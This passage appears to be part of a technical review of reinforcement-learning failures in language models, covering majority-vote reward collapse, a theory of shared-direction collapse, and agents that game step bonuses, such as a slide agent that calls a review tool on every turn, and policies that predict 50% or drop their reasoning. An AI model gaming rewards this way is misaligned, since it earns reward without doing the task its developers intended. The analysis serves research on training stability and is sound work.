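Self-certainty looked comparatively safe in this experiment, which covered one pass through the data. But Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that performance collapsed under self-certainty in every setting they tried. In *Two is better than one*, training with self-certainty reduced responses to templates of about 100 tokens.

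Majority-vote rewards at first gave accuracy on AIME and AMC as high as or higher than reference answers did, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL coefficient and number of responses, and training eventually degraded under nearly all settings. Combining the most stable settings delayed the collapse to about step 1,000, or four passes through the data.

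They call the eventual collapse inevitable, but their results don't show this. One of the models they tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned from long reasoning examples, and the accuracy of its majority-vote rewards stayed above 80% throughout the run. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model without that preparation, the accuracy fell to nearly zero by step 200. A longer run might have made the distilled model collapse too, but nobody has shown that it would.

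### Stable with 128 problems, unstable with 512

Whether training collapsed depended strongly on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

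They attribute the stability to local overfitting, in which the policy memorizes answers to a few problems without changing its general behavior. After 600 steps, the policy trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of only 0.057 from the original model, and the one trained on 512 had about twice that.

Repetition of the problems may contribute. In 600 steps, each problem in a set of 32 comes up 600 times, compared with about 38 times in a set of 512. Votes on the small set soon became nearly unanimous. Unanimous groups have zero advantages under GRPO, so the policy may stop changing before it degrades much.

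In one small experiment, even wrong majority votes did no harm. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was wrong. After step 100, the votes never matched the true answers, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. The policy may have learned to format its answers correctly, as in Xin and colleagues' runs with a format reward.

These results suggest using majority votes to adapt a model to a small set of test problems just before it answers them. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 in this way, accuracy rose and then held steady on both those problems and AIME 2024. However, the limits of 128 and 512 apply to one model and one training setup. Shafayat and colleagues doubled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by training it on 919 AIME problems.

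### The Model Collapse Step

The time a model takes to collapse under majority-vote training might indicate how much it would gain from training with a proper checker. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of responses for which the vote gives the same reward as a checker would. It reaches zero when every response gives the same wrong answer, since the vote then awards each response 1 and a checker would award it 0.

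The tests covered seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. Models that collapsed later also gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary training with reference answers. The step at which a model collapsed predicted those gains better than the gap between its pass@256 and pass@1 did. With settings that speed up the collapse, the seven tests would take about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for full training runs.

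In those fast tests, three models collapsed between steps 14 and 22, and four between steps 112 and 195. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect the difference between these two groups, and seven models are too few to show whether the measure ranks similar models reliably. The test run also needs reference answers, although He et al. present the measure as needing none, because reward accuracy as they define it compares the majority vote with the correct answer.

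### How undecided problems pull each other along

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for both the shared answer and the role of the number of problems. In this model there are N problems, each with two possible answers, plus and minus. The policy's preference on problem i is a logit

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is a parameter shared by all the problems, and λ is the strength of its effect. A logit of 0.5 means a 62% probability of plus, and −0.5 means 62% for minus. In a language model, v would stand for anything that shifts all answers in the same direction, such as a preference for a particular number.

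If the policy samples three answers and the majority earns the reward, the average push on a logit is

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of plus. The push is zero at 50%, rises to a maximum of 0.096 at 79%, and shrinks again as the policy approaches certainty.

Suppose half the problems favor plus at 62% and half favor minus at 62%. Their pushes on v are +0.058 and −0.058, which cancel out. If chance then moves v enough to raise every logit by 0.1, the plus problems push upward with 0.067 and the minus problems push downward with 0.047. The average push is now upward, so v rises further.

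Problems on which the model is confident have the opposite effect. If the model gives each problem's favored answer with 88% probability, the same shift changes the pushes to 0.076 upward and 0.084 downward, and v moves back. With three samples per problem, problems amplify a shared shift when this probability is below 79% and damp it when the probability is higher.

The amplification lasts only until sharpening makes the model confident in its answers. Each uᵢ changes only when its own problem comes up, in a fraction of steps proportional to 1/N, whereas every problem contributes to the shared shift v. Doubling N therefore doubles the time the answers remain undecided, but v grows as fast as before. If v grows large enough in that time, the answers to the problems on the weaker side change, and all the problems end up with the same answer.

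Ding calculates the number of problems at which this happens as roughly

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

with these quantities:

- N_c is the critical number of problems, above which training collapses.
- δ is the size of the initial shared shift, which comes from the randomness of sampling.
- λ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect on each problem.
- a is the initial confidence, the size of the logits before training.
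- F(a) is the push at that confidence.
- F* is the largest possible push, 0.096 for three samples.

For a = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is 4.61 and ln[F*/F(a)] is 0.514, so the critical number is 4.61 / (0.1² × 0.514), or about 900. Halving λ would quadruple this number, while reducing δ to 0.001 would raise it by only 50%.

### What the simulations and a small Transformer confirm

In simulations with a = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, Ding measured a critical number of about 536. The formula omits a constant that lowers the threshold, and δ arose from sampling rather than being set to 0.01. A δ of about 0.02, together with the constant, would reconcile the two numbers.

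The formula was better at predicting how the threshold changes. Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number from 5,750 to 60, close to the predicted inverse-square relation. Populations that began above the 79% boundary never collapsed, and none of their problems changed its answer, even in runs ten times as long. GRPO and the simpler algorithm used in most of the simulations had nearly the same threshold. Raising the number of samples per problem from 3 to 16 roughly tripled the threshold.

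Ding also trained a small Transformer to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. The network first learned from labeled examples until it was 82–92% accurate, and then trained on its own majority votes. In one version, the network had no parameter that could shift all answers in the same direction, and none of the 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared parameter back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause the collapse, at least in a network this small.

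Predicting a particular run's outcome from measurements of the initial network was much less successful. The predicted probability of collapse was on the correct side of 50% in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The predictions ranked the runs by risk fairly well, but their average probability of collapse was 46%, while 71% of runs collapsed. The theory predicted practically no amplification for one network, yet that network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The theory treats the strength of the shared and protective effects as fixed, but it changes as some of these networks learn.

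Ding did not test a pretrained language model. With a and δ as in the example, the formula would give a threshold between 128 and 512 problems if λ were between about 0.13 and 0.26, but nobody has measured λ in such a model. The formula therefore plausibly explains the pattern that He and colleagues found, but it did not predict their numbers.

The theory also suggests a remedy, which is a bonus for entropy across all the answers in a batch. Each problem can still settle on one answer, but the policy loses reward if all the problems settle on the same one. In the simulations, a bonus with a weight of 0.5 prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, it kept plus and minus answers balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network had adopted an arbitrary rule unrelated to the sums. Neither the reward nor the share of problems that receive the most common answer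 would have revealed this failure.

### Using more than one signal

The simplest protection is to stop at the peak, which Shafayat and colleagues recommend finding with a small validation set that has reference answers.

*Two is better than one* rewards each response for the fraction of the group that shares its answer and for self-certainty, a measure of the model's confidence. It normalizes the two rewards separately, as GDPO does, and combines them on the premise that they fail in different ways. With agreement alone, responses got longer and entropy rose, which resembles the random text that Shafayat and colleagues saw. Entropy fell almost to zero when self-certainty was the only reward.

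With separate normalization alone, the policy still collapsed at around step 240. The full method adds a penalty on changes to the 2% of tokens whose probability and advantage coincide most strongly. With this penalty, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept about 89% of its peak accuracy on GSM8K at step 340. The accuracy of the policies trained on a single reward had fallen to zero by then.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) rephrases each question and uses the votes on both versions. On three Qwen models, vote accuracy stayed stable, while it declined sharply under plain majority voting. A policy that gives one answer to everything would still match the majority on both versions, so the method makes collapse harder to reach but still rewards it. *RESTRAIN* uses the whole distribution of answers instead of only the most common one, and penalizes overconfident responses and problems on which the answers agree too little.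 In Ding's model, undecided problems amplify a shared shift, so reducing their influence could help. Once a policy has collapsed, however, its answers agree and the penalty for low agreement no longer applies.

A check from outside the policy removes the incentive to give the same answer to every problem. A compiler or proof checker can reject a wrong solution no matter how many responses agree on it, and neither becomes less reliable as the policy changes. He et al. tested a weaker form of this check on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution and then, under a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct, which is much easier than finding one.

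At around step 200 the accuracy of these judgments dropped as the policy learned to exploit them, but it recovered and stayed above 50%, and the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. The policy ended up more accurate than one trained on a confidence reward. The result depended on how well the model followed instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two verification prompts, while the instruction-tuned version improved from above 60% to above 80% with both. For Countdown, a short program would check solutions better than the model does. The experiment matters for tasks that no program can check, where the model's judgments may be less accurate than for arithmetic.

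### Models that tolerate weak rewards

According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the question of when training without labels works is still unsettled. Rahman and colleagues link the answer to how slowly the training reward saturates, defining saturation as the first step at which the reward reaches 99% of its maximum. When they trained three models on only eight mathematics problems with reference answers, the models differed widely.

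| Model | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 by then | Gain on AMC by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points | 18.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points | 12.7 points |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points | 8.8 points |

The Llama model earned full reward soonest and improved least on other problems. A language model judge found that the reasoning in many of the Llama model's correct responses did not support the answer, which suggests that the Llama model had memorized the eight answers. Models that saturated sooner did not always improve less, since Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated well before the mathematics model and gained slightly more on MATH-500.

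The same difference appeared when Rahman and colleagues replaced some reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Most models did about as well with up to 30% of the labels wrong as with clean labels. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains with 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama got worse from 50% upward. Llama's training reward on mathematics was nearly the same at every noise level, so it learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones.

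With majority-vote rewards on 1,024 problems, only the mathematics-trained Qwen models improved. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved temporarily on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged toward a single output.

A quick rise in reward is a warning sign only when models are compared on the same data. He and colleagues' runs on 32 problems reached agreement quickly and remained stable, because training soon exhausts a small set.

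To test whether prior preparation could change the outcome, Rahman and colleagues trained Llama3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. The prepared model took longer to saturate, its reasoning supported its answers more often, and it improved when trained with majority votes, noisy labels or scarce data. The instruction-tuned Llama did not improve in any of these conditions. A model trained on the same mathematical text and problems, but with final solutions and no reasoning, did not learn from majority votes. The worked reasoning therefore helped, but it changed the length and style of the responses as well as the quality of the reasoning, so the experiment does not establish that slower saturation itself protects a model.

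## Step bonuses that lead agents to repeat one action

Most of the models discussed so far answered a question in a single response. An agent instead works in turns, calling a tool or making a move, then reading the result before it chooses its next action. Researchers call a complete sequence of turns an episode, and a program may score the outcome only at the end of it.

Long episodes make the final reward harder to learn from. If a task takes 25 tool calls and each call succeeds 95% of the time, all of them succeed in only 28% of episodes. GRPO also gives every token in an episode the same advantage, so a bad call at turn 20 that lowers the final reward also lowers the advantage of the 19 good calls before it. Each action also changes what the agent sees next, so a policy that stops making slides, for example, never reaches the situations in which it could learn to improve them.

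Designers therefore add small rewards for single steps, such as a bonus for every call that runs without an error. The agent receives each reward immediately after the action that earned it. However, it also receives these rewards for actions that bring the task no closer to completion.

### A slide-making agent that made no slides

In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to produce business presentations. The agent could take up to 35 turns and had 14 tools for searching the web, writing an outline, generating and editing slides, and reviewing and finalizing the deck. They trained it using GRPO with only two responses per prompt and no KL penalty.

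A quality score from 0 to 1 combined six measures, including the structure of the slides, their appearance, and how well another model could guess the assignment from the slides alone. Each step earned

(change in quality) + (action bonus)

where the action bonus was 0.01 for a successful call, 0.1 for successfully finalizing the deck and −0.02 for a failed call. A separate scale applied during training, with −1 for a call that failed and −2 for output that the software could not read as a call.

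Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam justify the step reward as potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. This justification holds for the changes in quality, because they cancel. If one edit lowers quality by 0.1 and the next restores it, the two rewards add up to zero. But the bonuses of 0.01 accumulate even if the deck never changes.

The next table follows the main run, which used 48 demonstration episodes by a stronger model as the source of its prompts.

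| Training steps | Mean training reward | Quality of the saved policy | Presentations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–149 | −0.933 | – | – |
| 150–199 | −0.655 | 0.724 (step 200) | 46 of 48 |
| 200–249 | −0.593 | – | – |
| 250–299 | −0.375 | 0 (step 300) | 0 of 48 |
| 300–349 | −0.238 | – | – |
| 400–449 | −0.105 | – | – |
| 500 and later | −0.08 to −0.13 | 0 (step 1,000) | 0 of 48 |

At step 200 the policy was clearly better than an untuned Qwen model of the same size, which scored 0.544. By step 300 the policy took two productive actions and then called the review tool for the remaining 33 turns. At step 1,000 it called the review tool on all 35 turns and made no slides. The review tool reports on the deck and always succeeds, even when the deck is empty, so the episode earned the 0.01 step bonus 35 times, for a total of 0.35. The training reward improved for almost the whole run.

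### Why the safe action wins

Suppose a productive call succeeds with probability p and then raises quality by g. Under the step rewards it earns more than a review, on average, if

p(g + 0.01) − 0.02(1 − p) > 0.01

which simplifies to g > 0.03(1 − p)/p. At a success rate of 80%, the call has to raise quality by more than 0.0075. The first slide does so easily. Later slides add much less, since most of the quality measures are averages over the slides. In a deck of seven, the term that counts slides adds about 0.011 for each new one, and on that term alone a slide pays more than a review only if the call succeeds more than about 72% of the time. A web search before any slide exists adds nothing to quality, so it earns less than a review at any success rate below 100%.

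Over a whole episode, however, an agent that makes a deck of quality 0.724 in 22 successful turns earns a reward of about 1.0, nearly three times what the review loop earns. The bonus of 0.01 gave the loop a positive reward, but it cannot by itself explain why training produced the loop rather than finished presentations.

The training penalties explain more. If a call succeeds with probability p, and a success earns s while a failure earns −1, the average reward per call is ps − (1 − p).

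| Action | Chance of success | Reward for success | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Generate a slide | 95% | 0 | −0.05 |
| Generate a slide | 95% | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Generate a slide | 80% | 0.03 | −0.18 |
| Generate a slide | 95% | 0.10 | +0.05 |

A slide worth 0.03 would have to succeed more than 97% of the time to have a higher expected reward than a review. Successful calls appear to have earned nothing, because every minimum and maximum in the training log is a multiple of one sixteenth, as expected from averaging 16 responses with rewards of 0, −1 and −2. A few fractional scores for good slides, or even the bonus of 0.01, would have broken that pattern. If success earns nothing, a productive call can at best match the reward of a review.

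Training also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, so it probably scored short stretches of work instead of complete episodes. If so, the comparison left out the benefit of a finished deck many turns later.

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam blame the collapse on the missing KL penalty, the bonus of 0.01 and the groups of two, in which every advantage is +1, −1 or 0. The group size is a doubtful cause, because advantages that ignore the size of a reward also ignore the size of a penalty, so a slide that earned any reward would only have to succeed more than half the time. The proposed remedies include penalizing the use of tools that only report status, giving a smaller reward for each repeated use, and adding a KL penalty. None of these has been tested yet. A shorter run on three demonstrations reached a quality of 0.689 without collapsing, but it ended at step 200, before the point at which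 the main run collapsed.

### A video model that asked for the same frame

*FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer multiple-choice questions about long videos. The policy sees a few frames and can request more from a chosen interval, request the frame number at a given time, or answer. To encourage these actions, an early version of the reward added 0.2 if the policy requested a frame number at least once, whether or not its answer was correct.

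After the policy collapsed, it responded to a question about balloons bursting at 0:22 by requesting the frame number at 0:22 three times in a row and then guessing. Its reasoning consisted only of phrases about understanding "the question's question". When the bonus applied to requesting frames, the policy made several requests in one turn, surrounded by similarly meaningless text.

A correct answer still earned a reward of 1, so the bonus never made guessing more rewarding than solving the problem. The bonus mattered most in groups where every answer was wrong, because it alone determined the advantages there. The untrained model answered 27.8% of the questions correctly, and at that accuracy at least 7% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer.

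He and colleagues say that the policy repeated the action to accumulate reward. But they also describe the bonus for a frame number as given only once per episode, so the second and third requests earned no bonus. The bonus explains why the policy made the request without using the result. The repetition was not penalized, and may have been part of the general breakdown of the text.

Giving the bonus only for correct answers, which also helped with easy length rewards, ended this collapse. The agent still took some senseless actions, such as requesting a different interval from the one named in its reasoning. A program therefore gave zero reward to any episode in which the agent repeated an identical action, ignored a frame number it had just obtained, or contradicted its own reasoning. The final version scored 56.1% on Video-Holmes, a test of reasoning about short films, after training on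 that test's training set.

Requiring a correct answer did not make every step bonus safe. He and colleagues also tried a bonus of 0.2 for each additional turn, up to a total of 0.6. Training collapsed around step 270 when the bonus was given regardless of correctness, and around step 170 when it required a correct answer. Even with that requirement, a correct answer after three extra turns earned 1.6, compared with 1 for the same answer given immediately, so the reward still favored turns that contributed nothing. This explains why the number of turns rose at first, but not the crash, in which the number of turns fell sharply and the bonus fell too. He and colleagues attribute the crash to the general instability of training over many turns.

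A format reward caused the opposite behavior. An immediate answer, even a random one, almost always had the right format, while every further action risked a format error and a reward of zero. The policy soon stopped using its tools. The trade-off was the same as in the slide agent, except that the safe choice here was to answer without using tools.

### Predicting 50% for every choice

A policy can also settle on one safe output when it acts only once. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct pairs of gambles and asked what share of people would choose option B. One pair offered $27 for certain, or a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. For a prediction o and an actual share p, the reward was

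1 − |o − p|

plus up to 0.5 for the right format. With ordinary GRPO, the policy ended up writing the same reasoning every time, which computed the expected value of both gambles, and then predicted 50% whatever the result.

The reward did not favor predicting 50% over informed predictions, even though an even split is the most common human response in the data and a prediction of 50% can never be wrong by more than 50 points. Suppose the true share is either 70% or 30%. Predicting 50% always incurs a penalty of 0.2. Predicting one of those two values incurs no penalty if it is right and a penalty of 0.4 if it is wrong, so it does better on average when the policy picks the right one more than half the time.

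Zhu and colleagues tried squared error, cross-entropy (which penalizes confident mistakes heavily) and bonuses for varied predictions, but none of these prevented the collapse. They prevented it by no longer dividing by the group's standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. An invented example with two predictions per problem shows what the division does.

| Human choice of B | Predictions | Rewards | Advantages with division | Advantages without |
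|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% and 52% | 1.00 and 0.98 | +1 and −1 | +0.01 and −0.01 |
| 90% | 80% and 50% | 0.90 and 0.60 | +1 and −1 | +0.15 and −0.15 |

With the division, moving from 52% to 50% on an evenly split problem counts as much as moving from 50% to 80% on a lopsided one, and evenly split problems are common. The table may also explain why new error formulas didn't help. Squared error changes the sizes of the rewards but ranks these predictions in the same order, so the advantages in a group of two responses would stay the same. The formula matters somewhat more in the real groups, which had 12 responses.

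After the change, the mean squared error on unseen problems was 0.0148, compared with 0.0694 for the original model and 0.0144 for a model trained directly on the human data. Omitting the division doesn't always help. In the GDPO experiments, it kept the tool-calling model from learning its format. It also doesn't help when the data contain no pattern to learn. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human data with random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the policy again predicted 50% for everything, since no other prediction earns more on average. Its reasoning also turned into gibberish in several languages.

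### The Echo Trap

Agents can also fall into repetition when the reward depends on the result of the whole episode. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained agents in four environments:

- Bandit, a single choice between two named options with uncertain payoffs.
- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back.
- Frozen Lake, a grid that the agent must cross although it sometimes slips.
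- WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent looks for a product that fits a description.

They used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for the first three environments and a 3-billion-parameter model for WebShop, with 16 rollouts for each of eight starting situations and at most five turns per episode. They trained once with PPO and once with GRPO in each environment.

In Bandit and Sokoban, performance improved and then collapsed under both PPO and GRPO, though later under PPO. In Frozen Lake, GRPO was more stable. Performance did not collapse in WebShop, where the model was already fairly successful before training. Early Bandit responses reasoned in different ways about what the options' names might imply about risk, but later ones repeated a fixed template. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap, because the policy trains on its own text and keeps reinforcing phrases that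 once happened to earn a reward. The problem does not require many turns, since it also occurs in Bandit, which has only one, although Wang and colleagues present it as a problem of multi-turn training.

They looked for signs that appear before the reward falls. One is the reward spread, the standard deviation of the rewards for rollouts from the same starting point. Another is the size of the gradient, which determines how far an update moves the model's weights. The table gives the order of events in the PPO runs.

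| Environment | Reward spread | Average reward | Spike in gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Minimum near step 70 | Peak near step 120 | Step 170 |
| Frozen Lake | Sharp drop at step 40 | Collapse at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Sokoban | Collapse near step 10 | Collapse near step 10 | Step 110 |

The spread gave about 50 steps' warning in Bandit and Frozen Lake but none in Sokoban. Recovery was unlikely after the gradient spiked, so the spike is more useful for deciding to stop a run than for saving it. Entropy is harder to place in the sequence because Wang and colleagues give no step numbers for it. It declined smoothly in the stable GRPO run on Frozen Lake but jumped or moved erratically in the GRPO runs on Bandit and Sokoban.

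A falling spread can also mean that nearly every rollout succeeds. Performance on Frozen Lake was close to its best when the spread dropped. High variation doesn't rule out collapse either. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam at first mistook the varied rewards around step 300 for healthy diversity, but tests of the saved policy showed that it had already collapsed and the variation was left over from the original model.

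Wang and colleagues used the warning sign to counter the collapse by training only on the starting situations with the largest spread. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it for the whole run. GRPO benefited less. Their full method keeps only the top 25%, adds Clip-Higher and removes the KL penalty, which also lengthened the stable phase. This result fits poorly with the diagnosis in the slide case, where the lack of a KL penalty was thought to be a main cause.

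Rewarding only the outcome also let the agents' reasoning get shorter. Between the start of training and step 200, its average length fell from 66 tokens to 18 in Bandit and from 307 to 90 in Sokoban. This did little harm in Sokoban, because an agent trained to act without reasoning did about as well (20.7% success, compared with 21.5%).

### Reasoning that no longer depends on the problem

In *RAGEN-2*, a later study by much of the same group, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe a failure they call template collapse, which entropy cannot detect. The policy's reasoning varies from one attempt to the next, but it varies in the same way for every problem. This resembles answer collapse, except that the reasoning, and not necessarily the answer, no longer depends on the problem.

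The distinction follows from an identity in information theory. If X is the problem and Z the reasoning, then

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) measures how varied the reasoning is across all problems, and H(Z | X) measures how varied it is within a single problem, which is what entropy measurements track. The difference between the two is the mutual information I(X; Z), which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the problem.

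Suppose a policy picks one of four stock paragraphs with equal probability, whatever the puzzle. The entropy for each puzzle is ln 4, or 1.39, and so is the entropy over all puzzles, so the mutual information is zero. If the policy instead has a separate set of four paragraphs for each of two puzzles, the entropy for each puzzle is still 1.39, but the entropy over both is ln 8, or 2.08, and the mutual information is 0.69.

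Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the training batch, without a second model. For each piece of reasoning, they calculate the probability the policy assigns to it given each problem in the batch. They then check whether the problem that produced the reasoning gives the highest probability. With 64 problems, a policy whose reasoning ignores the problem would pass this check 1.6% of the time. A finer version compares the probability under the true problem with the average over all problems.

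In their runs, mutual information fell before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the mutual information measure had a rank correlation of 0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information is therefore a better guide than entropy, but still an imprecise one. Correct formatting was no guide, since some runs had almost perfect formatting but low mutual information.

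### Low reward variance as a cause

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to problems whose rollouts all earn similar rewards. These rollouts provide little signal about the task, but the KL penalty and the entropy bonus still apply, pushing the policy in roughly the same direction regardless of the problem. If such problems fill much of a batch, the policy's reasoning gradually stops reflecting the differences between problems.

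Reward variance, the square of the reward spread, had a correlation of 0.63 with task reward and −0.14 with entropy. The weak correlation with entropy supports the claim that entropy does not detect the problem. The correlation with task reward proves less than it seems to, because in difficult tasks better policies have a higher variance by arithmetic alone. When a rollout either succeeds or fails, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it rises from 0.09 at 10% success to 0.21 at 30%.

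A direct experiment on Sokoban is more convincing. At each step, the software sorted the puzzles by reward variance, and each of four runs trained on only one quarter of them.

| Puzzles used | Task success | Mutual information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

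The run on the lowest-variance puzzles had the lowest mutual information, although its entropy was the second highest. Low variance therefore harmed learning here.

The proposed mechanism may still be incomplete, because its derivation assumes that the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, so a small variance gives a small update. In ordinary GRPO, a small but nonzero variance still gives a full-sized update, driven largely by chance. Removing low-variance problems could therefore help by removing that noise as well as by limiting the influence of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus.

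### Filtering by reward variance

The remedy ranks the problems in each batch by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 90% of the total variance. If eight problems have variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the first two account for 9 of the total of 10, so the remedy discards the other six. In one set of Sokoban runs, it kept an average of 3.2 of 8 problems. Processing fewer problems shortened each training step by 26% to 41%.

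The table compares the best success rates of Qwen2.5-3B with and without the filter. MetaMathQA is a set of math problems that the agent may attempt more than once, and Countdown is the arithmetic puzzle described earlier.

| Algorithm | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2% → 21.3% | 66.8% → 68.9% | 90.8% → 93.6% | 95.7% → 97.3% |
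| GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1% → 11.7% | 23.2% → 23.8% | 91.2% → 92.6% | 96.5% → 97.9% |

The gains were largest for PPO on Sokoban and Frozen Lake, and small where the model already solved most problems. Dr. GRPO, whose advantages match the derivation most closely, gained the least. These are peak values, so they show the filter helped the policy learn more, but not how well it prevented a later decline.

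Wang and colleagues also tried keeping every puzzle and training only on the eight best and eight worst rollouts for each. Success on Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, but the mutual information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. Dropping whole puzzles instead raised success to 23.6% and mutual information to 1.80. A policy can apparently improve while its reasoning depends less on the problem, at least at these low success rates.

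The filter works best when some problems have much higher reward variance than others. In one GRPO run on Frozen Lake, the variances were all similar, and filtering lowered success by 5 points because it discarded problems that were about as informative as those it kept. The filter also requires the variance to reflect what the agent did. When Wang and colleagues made the ice on Frozen Lake more slippery, the filter still helped with up to half of the movement random. It no longer helped at 80% and above, because the rewards then differed mainly by luck.

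## When performance oscillates instead of collapsing

Hardly any of the training runs discussed so far oscillated, if oscillating means falling, recovering and falling again. Most rose and fell once, or dipped and recovered. The closest was NVIDIA's GRPO run on competition mathematics, which only just meets the definition because correctness began its second decline shortly before training ended. The two declines may also have had different causes, since the length reward was already near its maximum when the second began.

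### A recovery without reasoning

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a given benchmark. Public leaderboards supplied the right answers. The policy was supposed to reason first and then name the better idea, and its reward had three terms:

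- +3 for the right idea, −3 otherwise
- +0.5 for marking its reasoning properly, −0.5 otherwise
- +0.5 for marking its answer properly, −0.5 otherwise

They used DAPO with four responses per question, a limit of 3,600 tokens and a KL coefficient of only 0.00001.

As training approached step 24,000, responses suddenly grew very long and the reward dropped sharply. Responses then shrank to nine tokens, containing only the markers and the answer, and stayed that length while the reward climbed back to about its level before step 23,000.

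Mule and colleagues do not explain why responses grew, but the reward formula may explain why they then shrank. A response that reaches the limit while still reasoning has no answer and incomplete markers, so it would receive −4. Suppose three responses in a group do this and the fourth gives a wrong answer in the right format, for −2. Each long response then has an advantage of −0.58, while the short, wrong one has +1.73, the largest advantage possible in a group of four.

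Nothing in the reward then pushed response length back up. A nine-token response with the right answer earns the full 4 points, so reasoning could raise the reward only by making the answer right more often, which it apparently did not do on this task. Mule and colleagues report 72.7% accuracy for training directly with DAPO and 71.4% for a policy that first trained on a small set of reasoning examples and kept reasoning. A model trained only on the labels, without reasoning, reached 77.1%.

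The policy therefore stopped producing explanations but apparently remained accurate, so this was not length collapse. It was not oscillation either, because length and reward each settled after a single disturbance. A developer who watched only the reward would have seen a brief dip and a full recovery.

Mule and colleagues then penalized responses shorter than 600 characters and raised the KL coefficient tenfold. The policy began repeating three or four sentences before its answer. Response length had reversed direction again, but only because the developers changed the reward. A series of such fixes could make a curve oscillate even if no single reward would.

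### What can push a policy back

A curve can reverse repeatedly only if something opposes each movement. A KL penalty might do this when it is the only training signal, which happens in groups whose rewards are all equal. An undated blog post, *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, describes a run in which the penalty acted alone. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had to summarize Reddit posts in 20 characters, and each summary lost one point for every character above or below 20. Early in training, the policy began filling its responses with random numbers up to the 256-token limit. All eight responses to a prompt then had the same length and the same reward. With only the KL penalty left to optimize, training reduced the KL divergence, which stayed at about 0.05 for the rest of the run.

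The policy did not go back to writing summaries. A likely reason is that the KL penalty compares the policy with the original model on text the policy has already written. After 50 random digits, the original model also predicts more digits, so the penalty is small even though the response is useless. For performance to oscillate, the penalty would have to restore enough variety for the rewards to differ again, and the reward would then have to drive the policy back to the same output.

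The reward does not favor this outcome, although the blog post calls it reward hacking. A response of 256 characters receives a reward of −236, while an ordinary sentence of 100 characters receives −80. Something other than the reward's optimum must have led the policy there.

A second reward can also reverse a trend once the first is saturated. When every response in a group earns the first reward in full, only the second still produces advantages. If the behavior it favors makes the first reward harder to earn, the first starts to vary again and produces advantages too. Such a shift from one reward to the other seems to explain why correctness recovered in NVIDIA's run after the length reward had almost reached its maximum.

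A chat experiment shows another. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the quality score R, which comes from a reward model, by a factor for length:

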